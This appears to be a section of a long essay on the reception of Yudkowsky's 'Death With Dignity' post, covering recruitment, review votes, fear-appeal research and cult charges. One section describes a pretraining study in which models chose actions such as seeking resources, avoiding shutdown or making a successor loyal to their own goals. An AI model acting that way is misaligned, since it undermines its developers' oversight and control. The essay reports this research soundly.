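A later commenter on the post made a much bigger claim. They occasionally talked to new people, and thought the post might well be the main reason that more than half of those who entered the field in the year after it appeared had done so. The newcomers typically said they had not realised how dire things were, or had thought MIRI was taking care of it. The second remark matches what P. and Aditya wrote.

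Greenblatt thought the claim quite unlikely, though he said it might depend on what counts as getting into alignment, or on whether one gives more weight to the people who matter most. The estimate would presumably be higher if it included everyone who read a few papers than if it included only people who found research jobs. Habryka also thought a majority was a high bar, but over the previous one or two years he had heard newcomers mention the post very often, more than any other single post.

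Habryka's observation is the best evidence available, because he met many newcomers and was not guessing at their total number. But people who enter the field through LessWrong are more likely than others to meet him, since he runs the site. Suppose the post was the main reason 20 percent of newcomers joined, and these people are five times as likely as the rest to meet a regular of the forum. They would then make up 56 percent of the newcomers that regular meets, who could easily and honestly conclude that the post brought in a majority of all newcomers.

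Other events that year also influenced readers. *AGI Ruin* came out in June 2022 and carries much the same message. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and millions of people could see for themselves what AI could do. GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's article in *Time* followed in March 2023. Somebody who first became curious because of ChatGPT might then have found the post on LessWrong and named it as the thing that convinced them, though they might never have read it without ChatGPT, and another text might have convinced them if the post had not existed.

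Comparing newcomers from before and after December 2022 would help to separate these causes, but nobody in the discussion had such figures. The stories that researchers hear will also make the post look better for recruitment than it was. People who joined because of it meet other alignment researchers and tell them so, but researchers rarely hear from people it put off, like the two students.

### The post's later standing on LessWrong

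Each year, LessWrong users vote on older posts, after enough time has passed to see which ones lasted. They nominated 339 posts from 2022, with "Death With Dignity" in second place (RobertM, 2023, *The LessWrong 2022 Review*). It also came second in the final vote in January 2024. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* ranks it behind *AGI Ruin* and just ahead of Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*, among the 168 finalists from the 5,330 posts published in 2022.

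The post was not as far ahead in ordinary votes. A list of the year's posts headed by *AGI Ruin* shows "Death With Dignity" with 338 points and 545 comments. An essay on the cost of college, published the same day, has 363 points but only 41 comments. Readers argued about Yudkowsky's post far more than about others they liked equally well, which probably helped people remember it nearly two years later.

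Interests on the site had also changed by then. A commenter on *Vote in the LessWrong review! (LW 2022 Review voting phase)* argued that if AI posts took the top places, it would not necessarily be because they were better, since AI had been the main topic since 2022 and the readership had shifted towards it. The commenter wanted separate rankings for AI and everything else. Readers the post had driven away from the forum were also unlikely to vote against it.

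Voters could mark a post as good, important or extremely important, and only "good" is clearly praise. Someone who thought "Death With Dignity" had frightened many people for no good reason could still have considered it one of LessWrong's most important posts that year.

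## The charge that predicting failure helps cause it

A prediction can help make itself true, as when enough customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, causing it to fail. Critics have said that Yudkowsky's post, and AI pessimism in general, work in a similar way. AI_WAIFU worried that "ineffective doomerism" would lead people the field needed to stop working. Other commenters thought such messages damaged the field's credibility and put off possible allies. A newer charge is that text predicting hostile AI might teach AI models to be hostile, since they learn from text that people have written. Researchers have tested this claim more directly than the others, but it has the least to do with the post.

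### The cost of driving people away

Yudkowsky had offered dignity as a way to restore lost motivation. Critics said this fails for many readers, who accept his forecast of failure and stop trying.

Demoralising people does more harm if the pessimists are wrong about how likely survival was beforehand. Suppose, as an invented example, that the post discourages enough people to lower humanity's log odds of survival by one bit, which halves the odds. If the chance of survival was 1 percent, it falls to about 0.5 percent, a loss of half a percentage point. If it was 50 percent, it falls to about 33 percent, a loss of nearly 17 points.

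The same numbers limit how far the prediction could fulfil itself. If the chance of survival started at 1 percent, the post would cause only about one failure in 200, because humanity would have failed in the other cases anyway. If it started at 50 percent, the post would cause a quarter of the failures. With an effect of this size, a forecast of near-certain doom can cause a large share of the failure only if it was badly wrong to begin with.

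This only partly excuses a sincere pessimist, because nobody can be sure of being right. Someone who is 90 percent confident that the chance of survival is 1 percent, and otherwise thinks it is 50 percent, should expect the lost bit to lower the chance of survival by about 2.1 percentage points. Nearly four fifths of that expected loss comes from the possibility that they are wrong. Yudkowsky's own measure excuses even less, since a lost bit is the same loss of dignity whatever the odds.

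However, one bit is a large loss, and a message that repels some people may recruit others. The table below uses invented numbers. Except where noted, it assumes a field of 300 equally productive researchers, and it treats the odds of survival as proportional to their total work.

| Effect of the message | Work afterwards (300 before) | Change in bits | Chance of survival if it was 1% | Chance of survival if it was 50% |
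|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people leave and 30 join | 310 | +0.05 | 1.03% | 50.8% |
| 20 people leave who each did the work of two, and 30 join | 290 | −0.05 | 0.97% | 49.2% |
| 20 people leave, 30 join, and the 280 who stay work 5% less | 296 | −0.02 | 0.99% | 49.7% |
| Half the work stops and nobody joins | 150 | −1 | 0.5% | 33.3% |

In the first three rows, more people join than leave, but the message helps only in the first. A slight loss of energy among the 280 who stay does as much harm as losing 14 researchers, and would be much harder to notice.

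Some readers wrote that the post led them to give up on the field as students, and others that it led them to enter it. These accounts aren't enough to tell which row is closest to the truth, though nothing in them suggests that half the work stopped. A researcher who quits stops contributing at once, while a recruit may need years of training. If AGI is as close as Yudkowsky feared, some recruits will be trained too late to make up for the people who left.

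### Experiments on frightening messages

For decades, psychologists have studied fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to persuade people to do something about it. Most of this research has been in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

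On average, the messages worked. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw a frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Adding more fear to an already moderately frightening message made no clear difference. The researchers found no type of message, audience or recommended behaviour for which fear appeals backfired on average.

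That counts against the idea that frightening people usually paralyses them. But a health campaign normally recommends something that works, such as a vaccine, and Yudkowsky had told his readers that nothing they could do was likely to save them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 when the message assured people that the recommended action would help or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not. The effect was also 0.43 for things people have to do only once and 0.21 for things they have to keep doing, which is the category alignment research falls into.

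A further analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said the recommended action worked, 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it worked, and 0.23 when they cast doubt on it. On average, the messages that cast doubt still moved people in the intended direction, although some theories predict that such doubts make people do the opposite of what a message recommends.

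This is the closest thing to a test of the post in the research, but it is only partly reassuring. Only 17 comparisons, with 1,311 participants, used messages that cast doubt on the remedy, and some of the doubts were mild. One message warned that people can catch HIV even while using a condom, a much weaker claim than that everyone will catch it whatever they do. Some individual experiments found harm. In an experiment on bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, a frightening message that gave people little confidence in the remedy had an effect of −0.60, compared with 1.40 for one that gave them more confidence. Each figure comes from only 22 people.

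Unlike an ordinary warning, the post also replaces the goal of survival with that of dignity. In the psychologists' terms, Yudkowsky took away readers' confidence that their actions would lead to survival and tried to give them confidence that the same actions would bring dignity. None of these experiments tested that exchange. But the evidence that messages work better when people have confidence in the remedy suggests that the exchange might help readers who care about dignity and would do little for those who care only about surviving.

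Some psychologists also reject the generally favourable view of fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that frightening messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases.

### Talking about a danger and working on it

Climate change is a closer comparison than most health risks, because one person's effort makes little visible difference. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, note that even people worried about the climate may do nothing if they believe their actions don't matter. This is a more general version of AI_WAIFU's worry. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals about the environment had an average effect of only 0.06.

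Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest relevant experiment and found that a message can lead people to talk more about a problem without working more on it. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, they randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 methods of persuasion or to a control group that read a literary passage. The method designed to provoke negative emotions about climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other method.

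Participants could also help the climate by searching up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, a tedious task in which each completed page paid for a real tree. None of the 11 methods led people to complete more pages than the control group did, and the one that provoked negative emotions appeared to reduce the number.

This resembles what critics of the post feared, since a shocking announcement could attract hundreds of comments and little research. But the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, some of the reductions remained, while five other methods increased planting, though provoking negative emotions was not among them. The task is also a poor model of a career in alignment, because it involved only a few minutes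 of sorting numbers after an online survey.

### Experiments on messages about AI

A few researchers have tested messages about AI itself. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna reports a survey experiment from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article on how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. One article described only the dangers, one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

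The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the risk of an existential catastrophe the highest possible rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article also thought regulation would be more effective, which fits the finding that fear appeals work better when people believe the remedy will work.

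The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. The experiment found no sign that fear alone made the public withdraw, but it measured stated intentions, and the frightening article did not tell people that all their efforts would fail. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that, with only one article for each emotion, another difference between the articles could have caused the results.

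Extinction does worse when researchers compare it with other fears about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar result from a randomised trial in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. The trial measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

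These results don't contradict the Oxford experiment, because a warning about extinction may move people more than reading nothing but less than a warning about their children. That gives a group recruiting protesters a good reason to talk about something else first. The results have little bearing on the post, because Yudkowsky was writing for people who had mostly already heard the argument about extinction, and he was telling them how to live with it.

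Responses to an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's later book give a rough idea of how an audience's knowledge matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion of the book at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent afterwards. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them.

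The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group, so the event may not have caused all of the change. Some people who called themselves experts in the survey may also not have worked on alignment. Still, newcomers could plausibly move more than experts, who have already heard most of the arguments.

That is one reason to be careful about applying any of these experiments to alignment researchers. Most of the participants spent a few minutes on a message unrelated to their job. Researchers have spent years on AI risk, have colleagues who disagree with Yudkowsky, and would have to give up a career to act on despair. The experiments are probably more informative about students who are deciding whether to enter the field. Even among ordinary audiences, the average effect of fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis ranged from 0.14 for general-population samples to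 0.34 for university students, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A real test of this charge would require showing researchers a forecast of near-certain failure and then measuring how much work they did over the following year, which nobody seems to have done.

### Losing credibility and allies

DPiepgrass, who had found Yudkowsky's case incomplete, also thought his rhetoric would "burn bridges". DPiepgrass expected a period between the first AGI and the most dangerous kind when people could still do useful alignment work. During that period, technologists would point out that AGI had come and everyone was still alive, yet Yudkowsky was still repeating his "doomer nonsense". Few would listen if he protested that he had never said the first AGI would kill everyone. In DPiepgrass's view, pessimism would then have made the field a laughing stock when its advice mattered most.

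Another commenter under the post made the charge more bluntly, arguing that if the community really is trying to save the world, then constantly putting people off or making enemies of them makes the world a little more likely to end. Outsiders who dismiss the community as a cult are one example. The commenter could not understand why the community didn't hire public relations staff.

A participant who had worked in communications replied that some enemies are unavoidable. If Bob badly wants a giant explosion and you think it might kill everyone, you can't tell people so without upsetting Bob. The participant also argued that polishing a message suits people who already know which plan they want to carry out, but that the community was still looking for a plan and needed to keep thinking openly, even if that hurt its reputation.

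The critic disagreed. As far as the critic could see, the community's prominent opponents were people offended by other things, such as a discussion of race and intelligence, rather than AI developers who had been asked to stop, and the community could have avoided giving that offence without hiding anything it believed about AI. This distinction is sensible, but it weakens the charge against the post, because if careless remarks on other subjects caused most of the hostility, a gloomy forecast is not the main reason the field lacked allies.

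Some commenters thought Yudkowsky had brought the field more support than he had driven away. One argued that without him far fewer people would be convinced that AI is dangerous. Another agreed that he was exceptionally good at getting attention but thought he was terrible at getting people to do what he wanted, and suspected this was why he had become so despondent. The same commenter considered Sam Altman of OpenAI a genius at getting people to do what he wants.

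Hostile reactions from outside the field are easy to find. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people judge extreme risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering" and urged people to focus on the harms AI already causes. A week later, a *Washington Post* article called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Both pieces appeared more than a year after the post, when politicians had begun to discuss the subject. Their objection was to existential risk as a topic, and it would have applied equally to a more cheerful writer who took the danger as seriously.

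*Nature*'s editors also assumed that fear of a future catastrophe distracts people from present harms. If so, pessimists could reasonably expect opposition from people working on those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks, and the headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from those harms. Campaigners on the two issues may still compete for money and politicians' time, which the experiments didn't measure.

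In the Oxford experiment, readers found the purely frightening article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect on their view of the risk. Yudkowsky's post was far more extreme than that article and gave newcomers few reasons to accept its forecast, so it may well have seemed even less credible.

Events since the post have not fit this version of the charge. The public warnings of 2023 and the congressional bill of 2026 show that the field gained powerful allies despite the pessimism, though a less extreme message might have won more of them, or sooner. DPiepgrass's prediction was also about a later stage. If AI becomes generally more capable than people and no catastrophe follows for some time, politicians who listened in 2023 may feel that the pessimists misled them.

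### Text that teaches AI to misbehave

Alex Turner, who had objected to dignity as a source of motivation in 2022, later helped to popularise a different worry, which he called "self-fulfilling misalignment". In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model is trained on text that includes science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. When the model is later told that it is an AI assistant, it may behave the way AIs behave in that text.

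Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They credit essays by Turner, Joe Carlsmith and the pseudonymous writers janus and nostalgebraist with inspiring it. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

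The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad action always offered something useful to an AI with its own goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. One group of scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the artificial documents described similar situations. The other group came from textbooks and had no matching artificial documents, so it tested whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

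| What the model read about AI | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the charge. Models trained on what people normally write about AI chose badly more often than models trained on very little of it. But the filter removed about 9 percent of the documents, including general discussion of AI and stories about characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from serious warnings.

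Adding more text about bad behaviour had a much weaker effect, raising the rate by six percentage points on questions like those in the documents and not at all on the others. Before releasing a model, developers train it further to make it helpful and safe. After a simple version of that training, the model with extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But some of the harm lasted when they added such documents only near the end of the first stage of training.

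Text about well-behaved AI had the largest effect, which persisted after the further training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on this text chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, which required describing the danger too. Asking people to stop publishing warnings therefore looks like a poor remedy. Developers choose what their models are trained on and can add good examples instead. Doing so lowered the models' average score on ordinary tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

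The experiment was limited to choices between two written answers, which are much simpler than acting over days with real tools. Larger models with more thorough training may respond differently. The good examples also failed to prevent the known problem of a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour starting to misbehave more widely.

The study concerns everything people write about AI, and it did not test the effect of the April 2022 post. The post and all its comments might come to 150,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads), though that is only a guess. The study's artificial documents about badly behaved AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than 36,000 times that guess, and they raised the rate of bad choices by six points on one set of questions. The post is also mostly about how people should behave, and only briefly mentions an AI that plans to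 deceive its operators. Copies, quotations and replies would increase the post's share of the training text, but the internet contains many other sources from which a model could learn to expect hostile AI, including decades of science fiction.

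## The charge of cultishness

People had called MIRI a cult long before April 2022. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, encountered the worry when she started there. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) described it as a worry about people with an unusual ideology who claimed that the future of the world depended on a small group, including many of themselves. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, shared many people and ideas with MIRI.) Critics could now also point to the post, in which MIRI's founder told his readers that everybody would die and what attitude to take. Some readers joked about the charge. The commenter johnlawrenceaspden wrote, "There are no atheists in god-building doomsday cults," in reply to a reader who had described a father's advice to pray.

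"Cult" is often just an insult, and many scholars of religion avoid the word. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defined it in terms people can check, as an ideological organisation that depends on charismatic relationships and demands total commitment. In such relationships, followers are loyal to a leader because they believe he has exceptional gifts.

Critics of MIRI usually point to more specific signs. They say its supporters revere Yudkowsky, defer to his judgement and credit him with knowledge that outsiders can't access, all of which relate to charisma. They also say the group isolates its members and makes it hard to leave, which relates to commitment. People most often mention the prediction of catastrophe, but it isn't part of Zablocki's definition and is a poor test by itself, because epidemiologists predict catastrophes too.

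The evidence concerns both the majority of the post's readers, who knew Yudkowsky only from his writing, and a much smaller circle in Berkeley who worked, and sometimes lived, with people from MIRI and CFAR. Taylor's account, published six months before the post, is about the Berkeley circle.

### Deference to Yudkowsky

One reader upvoted the post because it revealed which future Yudkowsky thought most likely. The reader wrote that if Yudkowsky and MIRI expected this future, the reader did too, because their reasoning seemed very good "whenever I have an opportunity to examine it".

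People often trust experts for this kind of reason. But the reader had examined MIRI's reasoning on other questions and was now accepting a conclusion before Yudkowsky had published the full argument for it. Deference also makes agreement look stronger than it is. If a hundred people believe something only because Yudkowsky does, a newcomer will count 101 believers, though the other hundred add no evidence beyond his opinion.

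Deference to Yudkowsky could be stronger inside the Berkeley circle. Taylor heard several people say that humanity would have had no real chance without him. When she doubted that AGI would arrive soon, someone told her she must then consider herself better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging whose reasoning to trust. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. She considers him a philosopher of historical importance, though less significant than Kant, Turing or Einstein.

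Parts of the post do sound like a prophet addressing his followers. Yudkowsky refers to himself in the third person as "an Eliezer Yudkowsky" who is relatively safe to stand beside while the world ends, and he mentions "the last sane people". Yet he seems uncomfortable having fans. He describes himself as a fairly typical science-fiction fan with liberal and libertarian views, closer to the culture he grew up in than to any that may have formed later.

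Yudkowsky sounds most like a cult leader when his imagined reader suggests lying to supporters to keep them calm and generous. He tells this reader never to reason with expected utilities again, because it is "an art not meant for you". He would reserve this powerful method for people who consider a plan's wider consequences without being prompted, such as the consequences of robbing a bank for charity. But he wants everyone else to rely on their own sense of right and wrong, whereas a cult leader who distrusted his followers' reasoning would more likely tell them to rely on him.

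He also refuses to tell the imagined reader which world to believe in. He says people who feel obliged to give his view a small probability should seal it away in a corner of their minds and stay out of the way of "those gloomy people". This is a strange way to recruit anyone, but it is less reassuring as advice to outsiders, because he also asks them not to interfere with whatever hopeless plans the gloomy people seem to have.

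Yudkowsky's announcement that he had failed gave readers a reason to stop depending on him, and it weakened some readers' trust in MIRI. In a LessWrong discussion about three years later, one participant recalled "giving up faith in" the institute because of the post. They had believed that MIRI was working on a plan to solve the problem, and now felt personally responsible for getting it solved.

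### Knowledge kept from outsiders

When the post came out, some people had already read Yudkowsky's reasons in a private draft. One of them said the post would be worth a strong upvote if it were even 5 percent as good as the draft. At least three other commenters asked for a copy, and two of them left their email addresses. For two months, the public had the frightening conclusion without most of the argument, which only a few insiders had read.

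Yudkowsky published the list in June, which is good evidence against the charge of secret doctrine. Anyone could read it without joining anything, and Paul Christiano and others soon disputed it in public.

Yudkowsky did appeal to unpublished knowledge in the post's comments, while arguing about whether an AI that replaced humanity might have experiences worth having. Taylor, who comments on LessWrong as jessicata, thought that even an AI built to make paperclips might do interesting mathematics and have something like happiness. Yudkowsky replied that people who think this are making a factual mistake, and doubted that they would still disagree if they learned what he knows about minds and qualia (what experiences feel like from the inside). He expected them to insist that he couldn't know anything they didn't.

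One commenter was "getting really tired" of what they saw as Yudkowsky using claims of deep philosophical insight as a cudgel, and thought he could have published enough to make the claims credible with half the energy. Rob Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky had often mentioned an unwritten theory of qualia, but that his argument here didn't need it. Yudkowsky's argument was that the simplest ideas about consciousness come to mind first, so early guesses will tend to make it look simpler, and therefore more common among possible minds, than it is. That argument is reasonable and anyone can assess it, unlike his remark about what people would think if they knew what he knows.

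Secrecy is harder to avoid in alignment than in most fields, because a discovery that makes AI safer might also help someone build AI. A commenter called TekhneMakre asked how donors could support "sorcerers", meaning researchers whose best ideas might be too dangerous to share. TekhneMakre suggested that people could give them something like academic tenure without trusting opinions or following instructions that came from their secret work.

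According to one reply, researchers can show that a secret is valuable without revealing it by demonstrating what it does, letting an independent person evaluate it, or publishing other, similarly impressive work. The writer thought that without such evidence, outsiders should give almost no probability to the idea that a particular researcher's secrets could produce AGI. Many people in AI say they have such secrets, and many of them have achieved something.

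MIRI had some evidence of the last kind, since it had published mathematics that Taylor still counts among her best work. Its private research programme of 2017 largely failed, as MIRI acknowledged in 2020. That admission makes it unlikely that the institute was hiding a great discovery. It also distinguishes MIRI from groups that attract followers by hinting at hidden knowledge, which would have little reason to admit such a failure.

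The rules inside MIRI were strict while the programme lasted. Taylor says that researchers were not even supposed to ask one another about their projects, but were to describe them to an executive, who could introduce people working on similar ones. She also says that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because discussing dates openly might make it arrive sooner. Companies often protect their research in similar ways, but few believe that a blog post about forecasting could endanger the world. By April 2022 Yudkowsky was arguing for more openness, at least about the danger from AI.

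### Life around MIRI in 2017

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor gives the most detailed account of isolation and the risks of dissent. She writes that she and many others spent most of their social lives in the community, and some of them grew distant from old friends and relatives who didn't understand why the work was so important. They spent much of their free time "debugging", trying to find and fix faults in their own or each other's thinking. She feared that people would call her crazy and push her aside if her ideas were too strange.

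In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three other people close to MIRI or CFAR who had been admitted to psychiatric institutions. She thought the environment had contributed. After more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post could destroy the world, she came to believe that she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her mind.

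One incident seemed "culty" to Taylor at the time. Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, objected that a critic of the leadership was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to mean that people would struggle to act if they did not agree on a single leader. Years later, Salamon said she had worried about bias, because the critic was encouraging people to lower their opinions but not to raise them. An outsider can't tell from these recollections what Salamon meant, but both suggest at least one person at MIRI was losing some respect for Yudkowsky.

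Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed a different group for the breakdowns. He wrote that most or all of the people affected were involved with a circle around a former head of MIRI, or with an offshoot of that circle. In his account, the circle taught people to distrust MIRI and ordinary society, and encouraged them to take drugs. He conceded that he lacked hard evidence for some of this. If he is right, MIRI is less to blame, but the wider community is not much less so, because the circle recruited from people who knew MIRI and CFAR.

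His comment changed how readers received her account. Taylor reports in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that her post's score was above 200 before he replied and had fallen to 61 by the time she wrote her follow-up, when his comment stood at 382. Yudkowsky was among those who said she had left out something important. A critic could see this as a community protecting its institutions, but readers may have sincerely changed their minds after hearing the other side.

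One of MIRI's leaders responded mildly, writing that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered and worrying that a critical reply from a former employer might discourage others from speaking. Someone who had worked at CFAR rejected a similar claim that team members mixed mainly with each other and looked down on "normies". They said it matched "zero percent" of their experience, and that their friendships outside the community had grown stronger during those years. Both accounts can be true, since people in the same organisations moved in different social circles.

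Taylor does not think "cult" is the right complaint. She points out that ordinary companies can also damage their employees' mental health, that people commonly call startups cults, and that the details matter more than the category. Despite her complaints, she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

### Critics after the post

Most later critics also discussed the community rather than the post. In November 2022, a LessWrong writer called Valentine urged readers frightened of AI to leave what he described as a game, and compared leaving to getting sober. He thought much of their fear was a kind of hallucination. One reader agreed that paying attention to one's body helps, but objected to the all-or-nothing choice. The reader thought the people who did almost all the good and important work in history had probably been at many different stages of coming to terms with their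 emotions.

In another LessWrong discussion, somebody suggested that early trauma might explain why so many clever people expect disaster. A commenter doubted this and offered a better argument for caution, which was that ideas about enormous doom or salvation spread easily, and people who believe them often take drastic steps that turn out to be mistakes. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a prediction like Yudkowsky's, and equally for a prediction that AI will bring paradise.

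Bloomberg brought wider attention to reports of abuse in rationalist communities in March 2023. Such reports matter whether or not the communities are cults, but they provide little evidence about a post on the chances of solving alignment.

One later critic did discuss the post, and wanted it followed by a public examination of MIRI's failures. CFAR had held a private one. The critic was not invited, and remembered an attendee saying this was because the critic was "not a STEM person", although the critic had a master's degree in mathematics and statistics. Someone who attended guessed instead that the organisers wanted people who had worked at CFAR, but the critic knew of several guests who hadn't.

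This suggests a group that prefers to examine itself in private, though this argument took place publicly on LessWrong. The head of LessWrong replied that he had spent hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, reviewing the movement's mistakes or calling on others to do so, much of it in public comments. The critic did not think this amounted to an explanation of what had gone wrong.

### Why so many readers agree

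A commenter called M. Y. Zuo thought that nearly everyone commenting on the post was too pessimistic. Zuo suggested that an AI that was only partly aligned might still be useful, and might treat people as affectionate owners treat their dogs. Another reader replied that LessWrong had grown up around ideas that tend to lead to pessimism, so it attracts people who already find those ideas convincing, just as a Christian summer camp attracts many people who believe in God. The reader added that this doesn't make the ideas wrong.

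This kind of selection can produce a lot of agreement without any pressure. M. Y. Zuo, who had seen LessWrong users argue over the Sequences almost every month, was not satisfied. To Zuo, all that reasonable doubt now seemed to have vanished "like a distant dream". Zuo wondered whether even intelligent people prefer gloom once their emotions pass some threshold.

The comments contain more doubt than that suggests. AI_WAIFU's furious rejection of the post appears at the top, Christiano disputed most of its factual claims, and Vanessa Kosoy explained why she was more hopeful. Salamon had told the newcomer that readers did not all agree, but the newcomer still found the range of opinion narrow and had seen more debate over less controversial claims. Some readers also downvoted DPiepgrass's criticism, and DPiepgrass asked them to explain why.

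### What outsiders can infer

A commenter said his brother had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed "culty" and "obviously wrong". One of the brother's two main examples was Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish people who knew about it but had not helped create it. Yudkowsky had banned LessWrong users from discussing the idea. The other was a series of experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI and tried to talk a person into releasing it, then kept the conversations private. The commenter could not blame his brother, since he would not engage with a group he took for a doomsday cult either.

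The same commenter knew of a person with enormous cultural influence who lost interest in rationalism after hearing that it was associated with the far right, a claim the commenter considered false. In both cases the field lost a potential ally because of its reputation, but neither person was reacting to the post.

The commenter bn22 thought the accusation absurd, because this would be the only cult that asks for no contributions, promises no salvation or supernatural powers, and has no formal hierarchy. This describes LessWrong's readers well, since they can read everything without paying, but it fits MIRI less well because MIRI has executives and asks for donations. As for salvation, many in the community do hope that aligned AI will bring a wonderful future, but they expect everybody to share it, and the post offers its readers no escape from the death it predicts for everyone else.

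Another commenter, green_leaf, doubted that people who judge an idea by its supporters' status would have contributed much anyway. Yitz, who had criticised Yudkowsky's public relations, disagreed, arguing that nobody has time to investigate every strange group and that green_leaf had probably not studied Scientology deeply. Some groups that sound intelligent prove unsound on closer inspection, and some that sound insane may have something important to teach. Yitz therefore thought it often sensible to ignore a group that looks like a cult, even though this will sometimes be a mistake.

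How serious the mistake is depends on the stakes. Suppose someone thinks a strange warning has a 10 percent chance of being true, and that the people behind such warnings look like a cult 60 percent of the time when the warning is false but only 20 percent of the time when it is true. Learning that these people look like a cult should lower the chance to about 3.6 percent. That is low enough to ignore most warnings, but not a warning of human extinction. Anyone who has studied the arguments about AI can judge them directly and will learn much less from how the people making them behave.

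On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic wrote that slowing AI development had become a "sacred" value and that people reacted to dissent like members of a cult. Someone replied that this was a lazy critique, because anyone who disagrees with a group can call it a cult, whether or not it is one. The reply is right about the label, but the critic's specific complaint about how people treat dissenters deserves a separate answer.

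The post may still have made the bad impression worse. A newcomer, Deco, worried that technology leaders were already dismissing concerned people as "doomers", and said this was the first post they found after searching for AI risk on LessWrong. Yudkowsky tried the search and got a different result. Said Achmiz tried it four times with two search engines, and the post was never among the top results. Deco explained that the search had led to a general page about AI risk, where the post had the most eye-catching title. They expected most people arriving from elsewhere to read only the title or the summary, which contain the bleakest claims and almost none of the reasoning.

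### How well the charge fits

The signs are much easier to find in the Berkeley circle of 2017 than among the people who read the post:

| Sign | The post and its readers | The circle around MIRI and CFAR in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Revered leader | Present in some readers, though many mocked or corrected him | Present, on Taylor's account |
| Deference | Present in some readers | Strong in places, sometimes beyond what Yudkowsky would have approved |
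| Secret knowledge | Present for two months, until he published his reasons | Present, with strict rules about research |
| Predicted catastrophe | Present, without a date | Present, with some leaders expecting AGI within 20 years |
| Isolation | No sign of it | Accounts conflict |
| Cost of leaving | Almost none | Considerable for people whose work and friends were both in the community |

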